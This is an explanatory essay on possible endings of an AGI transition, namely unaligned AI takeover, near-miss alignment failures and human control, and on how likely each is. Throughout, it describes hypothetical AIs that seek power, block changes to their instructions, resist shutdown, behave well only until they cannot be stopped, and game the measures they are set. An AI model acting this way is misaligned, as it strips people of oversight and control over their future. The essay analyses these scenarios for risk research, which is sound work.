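# How an AGI transition could end: unaligned victory, near misses and human victory, and how likely each is

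## The three outcomes and what separates them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. The AGI transition is the period in which such systems arrive and begin to do most of the research, management and administration that people do now. Three outcomes cover most of the ways it could end. In a total unaligned victory, AI takes control and its goals have almost nothing to do with human values. In a near miss, the AI that shapes the outcome has goals close to human values, but the differences make the result bad. In a human victory, people, or AI acting as people intend, determine the long-run future. Other divisions are possible. For example, the computer scientist Boaz Barak sorts the bad endings alone into five overlapping groups in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026).

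A total unaligned victory might happen as follows. A company trains an AI to run its laboratories and factories, and automatically scores it on how fast the work gets done. The AI ends up pursuing something that only correlated with high scores in training, such as completing ever more tasks of one type. Once nobody can stop it, it seizes power stations and factories and runs them for that purpose. It has no ill will toward people, but they use land and electricity, and its goal gives it no reason to leave them any.

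A near miss might begin with a group of governments asking an AI to protect everyone from harm. The AI has learned nearly all of what people mean by harm, but not that confinement is a harm. It ends hunger, violence and most disease, but it also keeps the whole population in safe housing indefinitely. It blocks every attempt to change its instructions, because a change might put someone in danger. The ministers who gave the order keep their offices and titles but can no longer control the AI.

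In a human victory, the AI does what people tell it to do. Voters and governments might use it to cure diseases. They might argue over how to share the gains, and change its instructions when they change their minds. A single ruler could also give the instructions. That would still be a human victory, because the term depends only on who decides, however good or bad the future is.

In the threefold division, a "near miss" is an attempt to give an AI human values that narrowly fails and causes harm, perhaps on an enormous scale. This is almost the reverse of the term's older meaning in accident safety, where a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as two aircraft passing too close. AI governance has adopted the older meaning, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses the term that way.

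### How a capable system can pursue the wrong thing

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, require AI to do every kind of intellectual work much better than people. Their argument that AI could dominate humanity depends on this stronger definition, because a single machine with the abilities of a good graduate would not pose that threat.

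An AI is aligned if it pursues what the people it answers to intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. The word has other uses. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three in the machine-learning literature: carrying out tasks reliably, not worsening harmful trends in society, and not steering the world towards undesirable ends. They also point out that alignment is a relation, so a claim about it must specify what is aligned and what it is aligned to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "alignment target" for the people an AI is aligned to. The target might be everyone, an AI's users, or five executives, and an AI perfectly aligned to the executives could be a disaster for everybody else.

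A machine can be very capable and still have the wrong goal. A system has a goal, in the relevant sense, if it reliably picks actions that bring about a certain kind of result, and its capability is how well it does so. Training reinforces behaviour that scores well, whichever goal produced it, so it doesn't filter out a wrong goal that also leads to high scores. A clever system can work out what its makers meant, but knowing what they meant gives it no reason to pursue it.

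The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, describes two ways an AI system can end up with the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, developers or users give the system an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent could still find its way through the level, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that spot, which during training had always meant getting the coin.

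An agent that runs to the wrong spot in a game is very different from an AI with a secret agenda. Barak considers the failures of present models fairly mild and calls them "bounded misalignment". A model may follow the letter of an instruction but miss its spirit, or break a common-sense limit to finish a task, but it generally does not fake one task while secretly pursuing an unrelated aim. Barak does not rule out that such scheming will emerge as models become more capable. The difference matters for the three outcomes because a system that misreads its task may be only slightly off, whereas a hidden, unrelated aim could be anything.

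An AI takeover occurs when AI systems gain effectively all power against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world they fully control, and may therefore disempower the people trying to control them. A takeover can also be gradual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their own control weakens. Passive loss of control becomes a takeover when people want their power back and cannot get it.

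### Control, goals and results

The division rests on three separate questions: who ends up in control, how close the controlling goals are to human values, and how good the result is. Human control does not guarantee a good future, and an AI with nearly human goals would not necessarily bring about a nearly good one.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Holding an office is not enough. One group may have control where another has lost it, and a group can lose control over lesser matters while keeping it over greater ones. Outcomes are sorted here by who has control at the highest level, which is the ability to set the direction of civilisation and later change it.

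An AI's goal is close to human values if it consists largely of things people care about for their own sake, such as health, companionship, pleasure or freedom, even if it omits one of them or gets one wrong. It is far from human values if it includes those things only as means to something else, or not at all. Nobody has a way to measure this distance, and people disagree about values, so some outcomes could be classed as either a very bad near miss or a total unaligned victory, depending on who is judging.

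An AGI transition could end in more ways than survival or extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats three endpoints separately: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. People can be permanently disempowered while alive and prosperous. The worst outcome is suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth, and the risk of this is called a suffering risk or s-risk.

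Six example futures show how the answers combine:

| Example future | Who is in control | Controlling goals | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI turns the world's industry to a by-product of its training | AI | Far from human values | Almost nothing that people value survives | Total unaligned victory |
| An automated state stops serving its citizens | AI, behind human offices | Far from human values | People live on without freedom or influence | Total unaligned victory |
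| An AI guardian keeps everyone safe and confined | AI, behind human offices | Close, with freedom missing | Bad, and permanent | Near miss |
| An AI seizes power and rules well | AI | Close, except that it overrides human consent | Comfortable, but people have no say | Near miss, at its mildest |
| A dictator rules through an obedient AI | One person or a small group | The dictator's own | Terrible for nearly everyone else | Human victory |
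| A broad public directs an obedient AI | People at large | The public's own | Good, if the public chooses well | Human victory |

### Borderline cases

An AI that takes over and rules well is the hardest case to classify. Its subjects might be healthier, richer and more fairly treated than anyone alive today. An essay on the University of Cambridge's website raises the question of whether people are ready for "ethical overlords", who might restrict human choices so skilfully that nobody notices. Barak thinks a future under the control of AI, or of a few unelected people, is not a good one even with material plenty. Chin and colleagues also cite a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales that distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. It could dominate them by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them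 by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. A kindly AI ruler could avoid incapacitating people and still disenfranchise them.

A benevolent AI takeover counts as a near miss. Because the AI took power against human wishes, its goals go wrong on at least one thing people value, their say over their own future, and permanently losing that say is a bad result. Someone who doesn't value self-government will call the same future a success, so an estimate for near misses should show separately how much of it comes from benevolent takeovers. If people had freely chosen to hand power to the AI, and it governed as they intended, the outcome would count as a human victory.

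If people keep control of AI but use it to build a tyranny, that also counts as a human victory, though the name fits badly, because those living under the tyrant have lost control just as they would have to an AI. In the constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic includes both a global takeover by AI and an illegitimate seizure of power by people using AI among the outcomes it would consider most catastrophic. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, leans towards the view that a takeover by AI would be the less bad of the two.

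Even so, it is useful to separate the tyrant from the misaligned machine, because a single heading for all bad rulers would hide a tradeoff between the two dangers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse. A would-be dictator needs an AI that reliably carries out his plans, and many current alignment techniques make AI do what its operators want, which plausibly makes catastrophic misuse more likely. But they don't think the conflict is inevitable, because alignment comes in degrees and its target can be broad enough to include everyone.

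Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people, who may still have effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. These conditions can be used to test whether human control exists only on paper. If they still work, people can correct an AI that carries out a wrong reading of its orders, and the future remains in human hands. Otherwise the AI is in control whatever the law says, and the outcome is a near miss or an unaligned victory depending on how close its goals are to ours. By this test, the guardian in the earlier story is a near miss.

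The automated state fails the same test but leads to a different outcome. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a government in which AI provides most of the economic value and performs most of the functions of the state. Such a state might draft laws that suit machines better than human readers, and treat its citizens as threats or inconveniences. This is a total unaligned victory without a coup, because human institutions still exist in form but the interests that drive them are no longer those of the people inside them.

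A subtler kind of near miss can develop over time. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an AI statically aligned if its goals match its target's goals now, and dynamically aligned if its goals continue to match as the target's goals change. A powerful AI with only static alignment could start by doing what people want and end up enforcing those wishes after people have changed their minds. The outcome is a near miss if they can no longer redirect the AI and the result is bad.

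Some endings fit none of these three outcomes, so a full account needs a fourth category. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control without AI gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough. For example, a war or an engineered pandemic during the transition could permanently wreck civilisation and leave nobody in control.

### Probability mass and conditional probability

Probability mass is the share of total probability that someone gives to an outcome. If the outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, the shares sum to 100%, so raising one means lowering another. In an invented example that assumes AGI arrives, someone gives 25% to total unaligned victory, 15% to a near miss, 55% to human victory, and 5% to the remaining case, in which nobody is in control. The probability that AI ends up in control is then 25% + 15% = 40%.

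Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. To find it, divide the share in which both hold by the share in which the condition holds:

P(near miss | AI in control) = 15% ÷ 40% = 37.5%

Two people could put near misses at 15% and 37.5% and still agree, if the first means a share of all futures with AGI and the second means a share of only those that AI controls. The 15% is conditional on AGI arriving. If the chance of that within some period is 80%, the unconditional probability of a near miss for that period is 0.8 × 15% = 12%. Similarly, if 60% of human victories go well, the probability of a good future under human control is 0.6 × 55% = 33%.

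Knowing that a takeover has happened can also change what to expect of whoever is in charge. Forethought expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. But an AI that has seized power is not typical, because the seizure is evidence that its training went wrong. People willing to take over the world are also more likely than most to be callous or vengeful. How much a takeover should lower expectations of the AI's values depends on which part of its training failed. Forethought thinks the drop should be moderate, because developers might fail to make an AI accept human authority and still succeed in giving it fairly decent aims.

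## Total unaligned victory: how it comes about and what happens to people

Most accounts of how AI could take over begin with instrumental convergence, an idea that Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom set out between 2008 and 2012. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. People with very different final goals still want money, because it helps with most of them. According to instrumental convergence, power plays the same role for machines. If that is right, an AI could have a reason to take over even if its final goal is trivial or odd and nobody built it to want to rule.

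### Why many different goals lead to power

Suppose a company trains an AI to design batteries, and training leaves it with the final goal of producing as many high-scoring designs as possible. The AI can plan and understands its own situation. If the engineers switch it off or change its goal, it will produce fewer designs or none, so it has a reason to prevent both. More computers and electricity would let it produce more designs. The engineers control the switch, the training and the budget, and a government can overrule the engineers. If the AI could take all that control with little effort or risk, it would produce more designs that way than by doing its job. The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants to prove theorems or sell shoes.

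In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends the claim that power is useful for most goals. Power here means the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, and its forms include survival, resources and information. The argument for catastrophe needs two more premises, which Tarsney does not defend. The first is that developers cannot be very confident, before they deploy an AI, that they have trained out its tendency to seek power. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a very capable system can still have the wrong goal. The second is that a superhuman AI that wants power would be disastrous for people. It might take their power and keep it, use its own power for a ruinous final goal, or kill people because they could resist. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

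*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which has six premises about the world by 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways; (5) the problem grows until humanity has lost all power; and (6) this loss is an existential catastrophe. The argument fails if any one of these premises is false.

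Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to prove the link between goals and power mathematically. Their agent moves between states of the world, collects a reward in each, and plans so as to collect as much as it can. They define the power of a state *s* as:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and E averages over the goals the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience. The closer it is to 1, the more the agent values later rewards. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit when the agent is very patient. A state gives an agent power if the agent could do well from there under many different goals.

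A simplified example shows how the proof works. A patient AI can shut down for good, or it can stay on and then settle in state A or state B. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. Shutdown is the best choice in the two cases where its reward is 3, and staying on is best in the other four. If the AI could stay on and settle in any of 99 states instead of two, shutdown would be best in only one case in a hundred. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, and conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

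Tarsney uses a more general model and concludes, more cautiously, that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. A laboratory job and a bank job open different possibilities, for example, and which gives a person more power depends on what that person wants. The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, because whatever the agent wants, no option can serve it better than one that would let it bring about any outcome. Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of AI systems that could take over, which makes it harder to learn about those systems by watching weaker ones.

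### Where the argument can fail

Power can be useful to an AI without the AI pursuing it. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it, and that many are likely to pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. The case for a total unaligned victory depends on the third claim, which is much harder to establish than the first. Most people could use the money in a bank but would not rob it, even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons.

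The misalignment therefore has to be severe. In Thorstad's example, an AI that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but harmless. A dangerous AI either gives far too little weight to human disempowerment or values something else so much that it outweighs everything else. Thorstad doubts that training will produce such an AI, and points out that many known cases of misgeneralised goals involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, a language model far behind today's best, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

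That test is weak evidence about a takeover, because the model had nothing to gain from any other answer and a system with a hidden aim would have answered the same way. But it does count against the old idea that a machine would be too literal-minded to see what is wrong with its instructions.

Thorstad's objection to the mathematical proof is stronger. Suppose we replace the model's single off state with a huge network of idle states, where the AI does nothing but count sheep and from which it can never return. By the same method of counting, most goals now favour entering the network, although the AI would be as harmless there as if it were off. The result therefore depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Training also doesn't pick goals at random, so the share of possible goals that favour staying on is not the probability that a trained AI will have one of them. This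 objection doesn't affect the battery example, which shows what would serve a particular goal but not how likely an AI is to have such a goal.

Several features of an AI, or of its surroundings, could also weaken its reasons for a takeover.

**Bounded goals.** Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung contrast a closed-ended goal, such as having fun tonight, with an open-ended one, such as maximising pleasure, which has no limit in time or space. An AI that has to deliver one battery design by Friday gains little from owning the world's factories. They still expect developers to build open-ended systems, because the incentives to do so are strong. They also consider the philosopher Sharadin's objection that extreme power often promotes a goal no better than moderate power does, and has drawbacks of its own. They reply that an AI far superior to people would find it easy to take over, and could pursue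 power alongside more direct methods.

**No overall goal.** An AI might be a set of learned habits, each triggered by certain situations, and such a system may never pursue one aim to its extreme. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that planning is so useful that any AGI will be able to do it, and that any system that can plan will recognize that power is useful.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely, because its rewards come late, and make the AI readier to accept a deal. If an AI valued a result half as much for every month it had to wait, the rewards of a takeover that took a year would be worth about 1/4,000 of what they would be worth today.

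**Bargains with people.** People might offer an AI a secure tenth of the world's resources if it doesn't attempt a takeover. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of seizing everything and expects to lose everything if it fails. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it prefers the gamble, because a 30% chance of everything is worth more to it than a certain 10%. If a tenth is all it can use, it takes the deal, provided that it and the people each trust the other to keep their word.

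**Rival AIs.** Systems of similar strength could block each other from taking over, and an AI that expects to lose a fight has less reason to start one. They could also join forces against people and divide the gains. Thorstad cites another reason for restraint, suggested by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. An AI that wants to keep its options open may lose some by disempowering people, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

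Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the danger would remain even if every argument from instrumental convergence failed, because people need very specific conditions to live well and most possible goals would not preserve those conditions. They compare misaligned AGI to superintelligent aliens who are on their way to Earth, could enslave or destroy humanity, and have intentions nobody can predict. Few people would be reassured if all existing theories of how the aliens would behave turned out to be flawed.

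### Routes to a takeover

Takeover scenarios differ mainly in how suddenly AI becomes powerful, whether one system or many end up in charge, and how the AI's goals go wrong. The table sorts the main routes by these three features, and its last column uses the earlier distinction between misspecified and misgeneralised goals.

| Route | Speed | One AI or many | Source of the misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
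| One system improves itself until nobody can resist it | Sudden | One | Misspecified or misgeneralised |
| Several systems leap ahead together and divide the economy between them | Sudden | Many | Misspecified: each maximises output in its own industry |
| Institutions hand their work to AI that improves the official statistics | Gradual | Many | Misspecified: the statistics only partly track what people want |
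| Automated firms expand production until people lack farmland and water | Gradual | Many | Misspecified, and more crudely |
| Systems behave well for years, then seize control during a war or disaster | Gradual | Many | Misgeneralised: for example, a goal of avoiding shutdown |
| One system pulls ahead of many similar ones | Gradual | One | Misspecified or misgeneralised |

The speed of a takeover determines how many chances people get to correct a mistake. In a sudden takeover, they may be unable to recover from the first serious failure. A gradual one leaves time for accidents to lead to investigations and new laws, but it also gives companies and governments time to become dependent on AI systems. Competition makes that dependence harder to reverse, since a country that switches its AI off falls behind those that don't.

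The quality of the target an AI is given matters most on the gradual routes. A police AI that has to reduce reported crime can prevent burglaries, or it can make them harder to report. As systems grow more capable, faking a measurement becomes easier than improving what it measures. A rich set of measurements is hard to fake all at once, so life under AI that pursues them might stay good for a long time, and some people might survive even after humans lose control. AI that only maximises production has no such reason to make life look good, so its early failures would be easier to see and would give people a warning. But developers may patch each failure as it appears, which could either solve the problem or hide it until the systems are too strong to correct.

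A misgeneralised goal can give less warning. An AI whose main goal is to avoid shutdown will obey while disobedience would get it shut down, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do once nobody can stop it. If one system takes over suddenly, how its goal went wrong probably makes little difference to the victims. It might matter before the takeover, because people can bargain more easily with an AI whose goal they understand.

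### Would an indifferent AI kill everyone?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no interest in people would still kill them. It could take the energy in plants and animals as well as the Sun's far greater supply, and enclosing the Sun to capture its power would freeze the Earth. People who have built one superintelligence might also build another, and killing them looks easier than guarding against that forever.

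Soares does not expect trade to protect people either. Horses did useful work until the car arrived, and then their numbers collapsed. Many of the remaining horses are kept because some people like them. An AI that could rearrange the atoms of a human worker into a better worker would have no economic reason to keep the human.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that Soares's essay leaves out how little an AI would give up by sparing people, which he guesses is between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on causes they barely care about. Even a very faint wish for people to survive would therefore outweigh the gain from killing them. Christiano still puts the chance of billions of deaths at about 50%, mostly for other reasons. AIs at war with each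 other might seize whatever people need, because a lead of a few days can decide who wins. A weak AI might carry out threats to make people surrender. Or an AI might want something else that people get in the way of, such as turning the Earth into a data centre.

Soares and Christiano are partly answering different questions. Soares asks what an AI would do if it did not care about people at all, while Christiano asks what people should expect from the AI they are likely to get. But they also disagree about how hard it is to make an AI care a little. Soares thinks that a slight concern for people that lasts as the AI becomes more capable is almost as hard to achieve as full alignment. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. In that case, he expects it to build an improved substitute for humanity, which he counts as killing us.

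### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

Based on these considerations, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, there would be about a 25% chance of extinction, and the expected share of people alive at the time who would die is about 50%. Extinction here means that everyone is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. Death includes any change to someone's mind that they never agreed to and would consider as bad as dying. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

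People could die in three ways. Industrial expansion might make the Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. The AI's goals might include killing people, or changing them so much that it amounts to killing them. The takeover itself might kill many people, because mass killing helps an AI win or keep power afterwards. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could also kill many.

Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would set the AIs back mainly by delaying their industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. They would lose some resources in that time because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach, but probably well under a billionth of what they will eventually have. Preserving the Earth as well would take more, though probably still under a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them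 as software might take only a trillionth, so survival need not mean anything like ordinary life. An AI that cared only slightly about people might destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter.

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least this slight motivation. It might have picked up some concern for people in training. Alternatively, someone else might pay it to spare them, such as aliens it meets later. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which agents who can never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. The chance that a slight motivation fails to save people is about 20%. The AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, or caught in an industrial race with other AIs, or it might never get round to such a minor priority. That gives:

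0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about 70%

There is also perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares a good deal more, with a motivation above one part in a thousand. This would override most of the obstacles and lowers the 20% to about 15%:

0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

In the remaining 28% of takeovers, nothing protects people from industrial expansion. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly, so Greenblatt rounds this down to a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance of extinction. Greenblatt does not derive the 15% separately, but it equals the chance that the AI has no motivation to spare people. In expectation, expansion kills roughly 30% of people, with 15 percentage points from extinction, about 7 from other futures in which most people die, and about 7 from futures with smaller losses.

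An active wish to kill or transform people adds a 4% chance of extinction, within an 8% chance of many deaths. If expansion has not already caused extinction, the takeover itself adds 5%, and kills about 25% of people in expectation. Greenblatt does not show how the extinction figures combine. If the three causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes extinction is:

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%

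Simply adding them gives 24%, and Greenblatt rounds to about 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he estimates that 35% of people die:

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51, or about 50%

The 35% is consistent with the earlier figures. Without extinction, expansion kills about 16% of people in expectation, the takeover about 21%, and the wish to kill about 3%. About 64% of people survive all three (0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97), so about 36% die.

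All these numbers are conditional on a takeover. Someone who gives a takeover a 40% chance and accepts Greenblatt's figures should put extinction by this path at 10%. Most futures in which people survive a takeover would still count as total unaligned victories, because an AI that spends a billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive has goals that have almost nothing to do with human values.

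### Which premises the critics reject

The estimate depends heavily on the 85% chance that the AI cares slightly. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes accepts that slight concern would save people but puts the chance of it at no more than 10 to 15%. The commenter assigns about 1% to concern that comes from training, about 1% to acausal trade with humans elsewhere who solved alignment, and most of the rest to possible deals with aliens. The commenter argues that developers who had managed to make an AI care about real humans would probably have prevented the takeover too. Replacing the 85% with the commenter's figure raises the chance that the AI has no motive to spare people from 15% to between 85 and 90%, which also raises the chance of extinction. Soares also rejects the premise that the AI would probably care slightly.

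Hardly any evidence bears on this number. The commenter assumes that alignment mostly succeeds or fails as a whole, and current systems do not obviously work like that. Developers train them on human writing and reward them for being considerate, so a system could keep some concern for people and still reject human authority. But that concern would help people only if it were for actual people, since an AI that likes approving messages from humans could get more of them from a simulation.

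Another objection accepts that AI might spare people, but holds that few takeovers would kill a middling share of them. If an AI's factories were slowly making the planet uninhabitable, people would fight back, which would give the AI a reason to kill them all. Armies, hospitals and power grids protect whole populations until they fail, and deaths can rise sharply once they do. An AI strong enough to kill half of humanity on purpose could probably kill the rest. If takeovers killed either almost nobody or everybody, an expected death toll of 50% would mean roughly a 50% chance of extinction, twice Greenblatt's figure. A commenter on Soares's essay once gave estimates closer to this, with a 50% chance that the AI kills more than 99% of people and, if it does, a two-thirds chance that it kills everyone, for a 33% chance of extinction. The commenter later lowered both figures.

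The polarised view seems right about a superintelligence that faces no rivals, but it is less convincing for weaker systems. An engineered pandemic released in a failed takeover might kill billions of people but leave billions alive, and the AI that eventually wins might have no particular reason to pursue the survivors.

The most hopeful view rejects the earlier premise that an AI with other goals would want to dominate people. Species with different aims usually find some way to coexist. People look after bees because bees pollinate crops, mostly avoid jellyfish, and ignore plankton. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy another species, but also easier to avoid it or cooperate with it. On this view, a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, and a catastrophe is possible but much less likely.

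The analogy is weak because people do not boil the sea. Most human projects leave the oceans habitable for plankton, so plankton have survived human indifference. Many rainforest species have not, though nobody wished them any harm. If an AI's projects stay small, indifference could be safe. If they grow to the scale that Greenblatt and Soares describe, people would need the AI to make some effort to keep them alive. Cooperation has a limit too. As in Soares's example of horses, the benefit lasts only until the stronger party can build something better. A bargain struck while people are still useful might save lives, but only if the AI keeps honouring it after they stop being useful.

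### How bad would an unaligned universe be?

Greenblatt expects a takeover to make the long-run future much less good even if nobody dies, because AIs would control nearly all the resources that a civilisation from Earth could ever reach. Soares, who cares mostly about those resources, expects a misaligned superintelligence to leave them close to worthless, covered in some simple repeated structure with nobody there to experience anything. A good future depends on many separate things, and he sees no reason for training to produce a goal that includes them. He also suspects that consciousness came about through accidents of human evolution, and that a machine could be extremely good at steering the world without being conscious.

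*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* disputes this kind of pessimism, arguing that people who expect no value from unaligned AI are often picturing a paperclip maximiser, a stock example of an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. Actual systems might be much less alien. They might also be conscious, perhaps more richly than people are. If their experience could be that rich, even a modest chance that they are conscious could matter a lot morally, at least to someone who judges a future by the total amount of good experience in it. Nobody has a theory of consciousness good enough to settle whether such systems would be conscious, so confidence either way seems misplaced.

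Christiano distinguishes between whether people should avoid mistreating an AI and whether the AI would do anything worthwhile if it spread through the universe. Sympathy for AI tends to blur these questions, but the answer could be yes to the first and no to the second. The AI's spread might resemble a child growing up and making its own choices, or an automated corporation that goes on maximising profit after its customers are gone. In either case, a machine that is good at seeming human could win people's sympathy.

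Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be worth handing the future to. In his example, researchers rerun evolution inside a computer until a civilisation appears, then give that civilisation control of the real world. Nobody has aligned it with human wishes, but it arose in much the same way as humanity did. Anyone who hopes that powerful aliens would treat humanity decently has some reason to treat these minds decently too, and might prefer their rule to a serious risk that everyone dies. Christiano admits that this is an implausible way to build an AI. If the argument works, though, an unaligned future could still be valuable, depending on which minds inherit it.

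It is hard to say where an AI built with present methods would fall. It would be less alien than a mind picked at random, because it would have learned from human writing, but it would also have overridden the wishes of everyone alive, which is a bad sign about the rest of its values. The result could even be worse than an empty universe, because an AI indifferent to suffering might create huge numbers of workers that feel pain if pain made them work better. Christiano would much rather have an aligned AI than gamble on a good successor. People could then take as long as they liked to decide whether the machines would use the future well, and could still hand it over later if they decided so.

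## How an almost correct goal can produce a terrible result

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something with detailed human values shapes it. He claimed that losing one component of those values can be enough to ruin the future, so even an AI with nearly human goals could produce a terrible one. The danger comes from strong optimisation, a very wide search for whatever scores highest on some goal. If the goal leaves out something people value, a strong optimiser will sacrifice it completely for even a slight gain in the score.

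In each of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI's goal leaves out one thing that people value. An AI that shares every human value except the dislike of repetition might work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another AI might know which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real. It would produce the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend when there was no discovery or friend. A third might value discoveries but not conscious experience, and fill the universe with machines that make discoveries but feel nothing. Yudkowsky is unsure whether this last case is possible.

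Yudkowsky does not expect a superintelligence to develop a need for novelty by itself, because he thinks this need is a peculiarity of human evolution. Any agent benefits from exploring for a while, because it may find something better, but most possible optimisers would stop once exploring was no longer useful and then repeat the best option they had found.

In another essay from the same month, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky picks sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities that matter most, and says we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only those three. If that is right, an AI could get many other details wrong without ruining the future.

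### A proof that leaving something out can be ruinous

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this idea in a model where people care about several features of the world. A function U measures how good they find each state of the world, and it rises whenever any feature rises. The features compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. People give an AI a proxy, a stand-in goal that covers only some of the features, and the AI maximizes it.

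A made-up example with two features shows what happens. People value longevity (*x*) and comfort (*y*) equally, but they tell an AI health service to maximise longevity alone. Both features are scored in points, and a negative comfort score means suffering:

U = *x* + *y*, where *x*² + 10*y* ≤ 100 and *x* ≥ 0

The squared term means that each extra point of longevity uses more resources than the last. At the start, longevity is 0 and comfort is 10. The AI then raises longevity by taking resources away from comfort:

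| Longevity (the AI's goal) | Comfort (left out) | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

The AI does better by its own measure in every row. People also gain at first, because early increases in longevity reduce comfort only a little. Their total peaks at 12.5, and after that each extra point of longevity lowers comfort by more than a point. How badly people end up depends on how far comfort can fall. If it cannot fall below 0, the AI has to stop at a longevity of 10, and people end up exactly as well off as they began. If it can fall to −80, their total ends up at −50.

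Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two results that hold whichever features the proxy leaves out and whatever method the AI uses. First, if the AI settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. Second, for any level of U, however low, the AI will eventually push people down to that level or below it, provided that the floor of some missing feature is low enough.

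The second result requires that, for any value *u*, the set of states that are both achievable and worth at least *u* to people be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, you reach a state that is either impossible or bad. The example meets this condition because each further point of longevity requires giving up more comfort than the last. If giving up a point of comfort always added two points of longevity, the condition would fail, because people's total would keep rising as comfort fell. The total would reach 100 when comfort was −80 and longevity was 180. The theorem therefore applies only where trade-offs that look good at first eventually turn bad.

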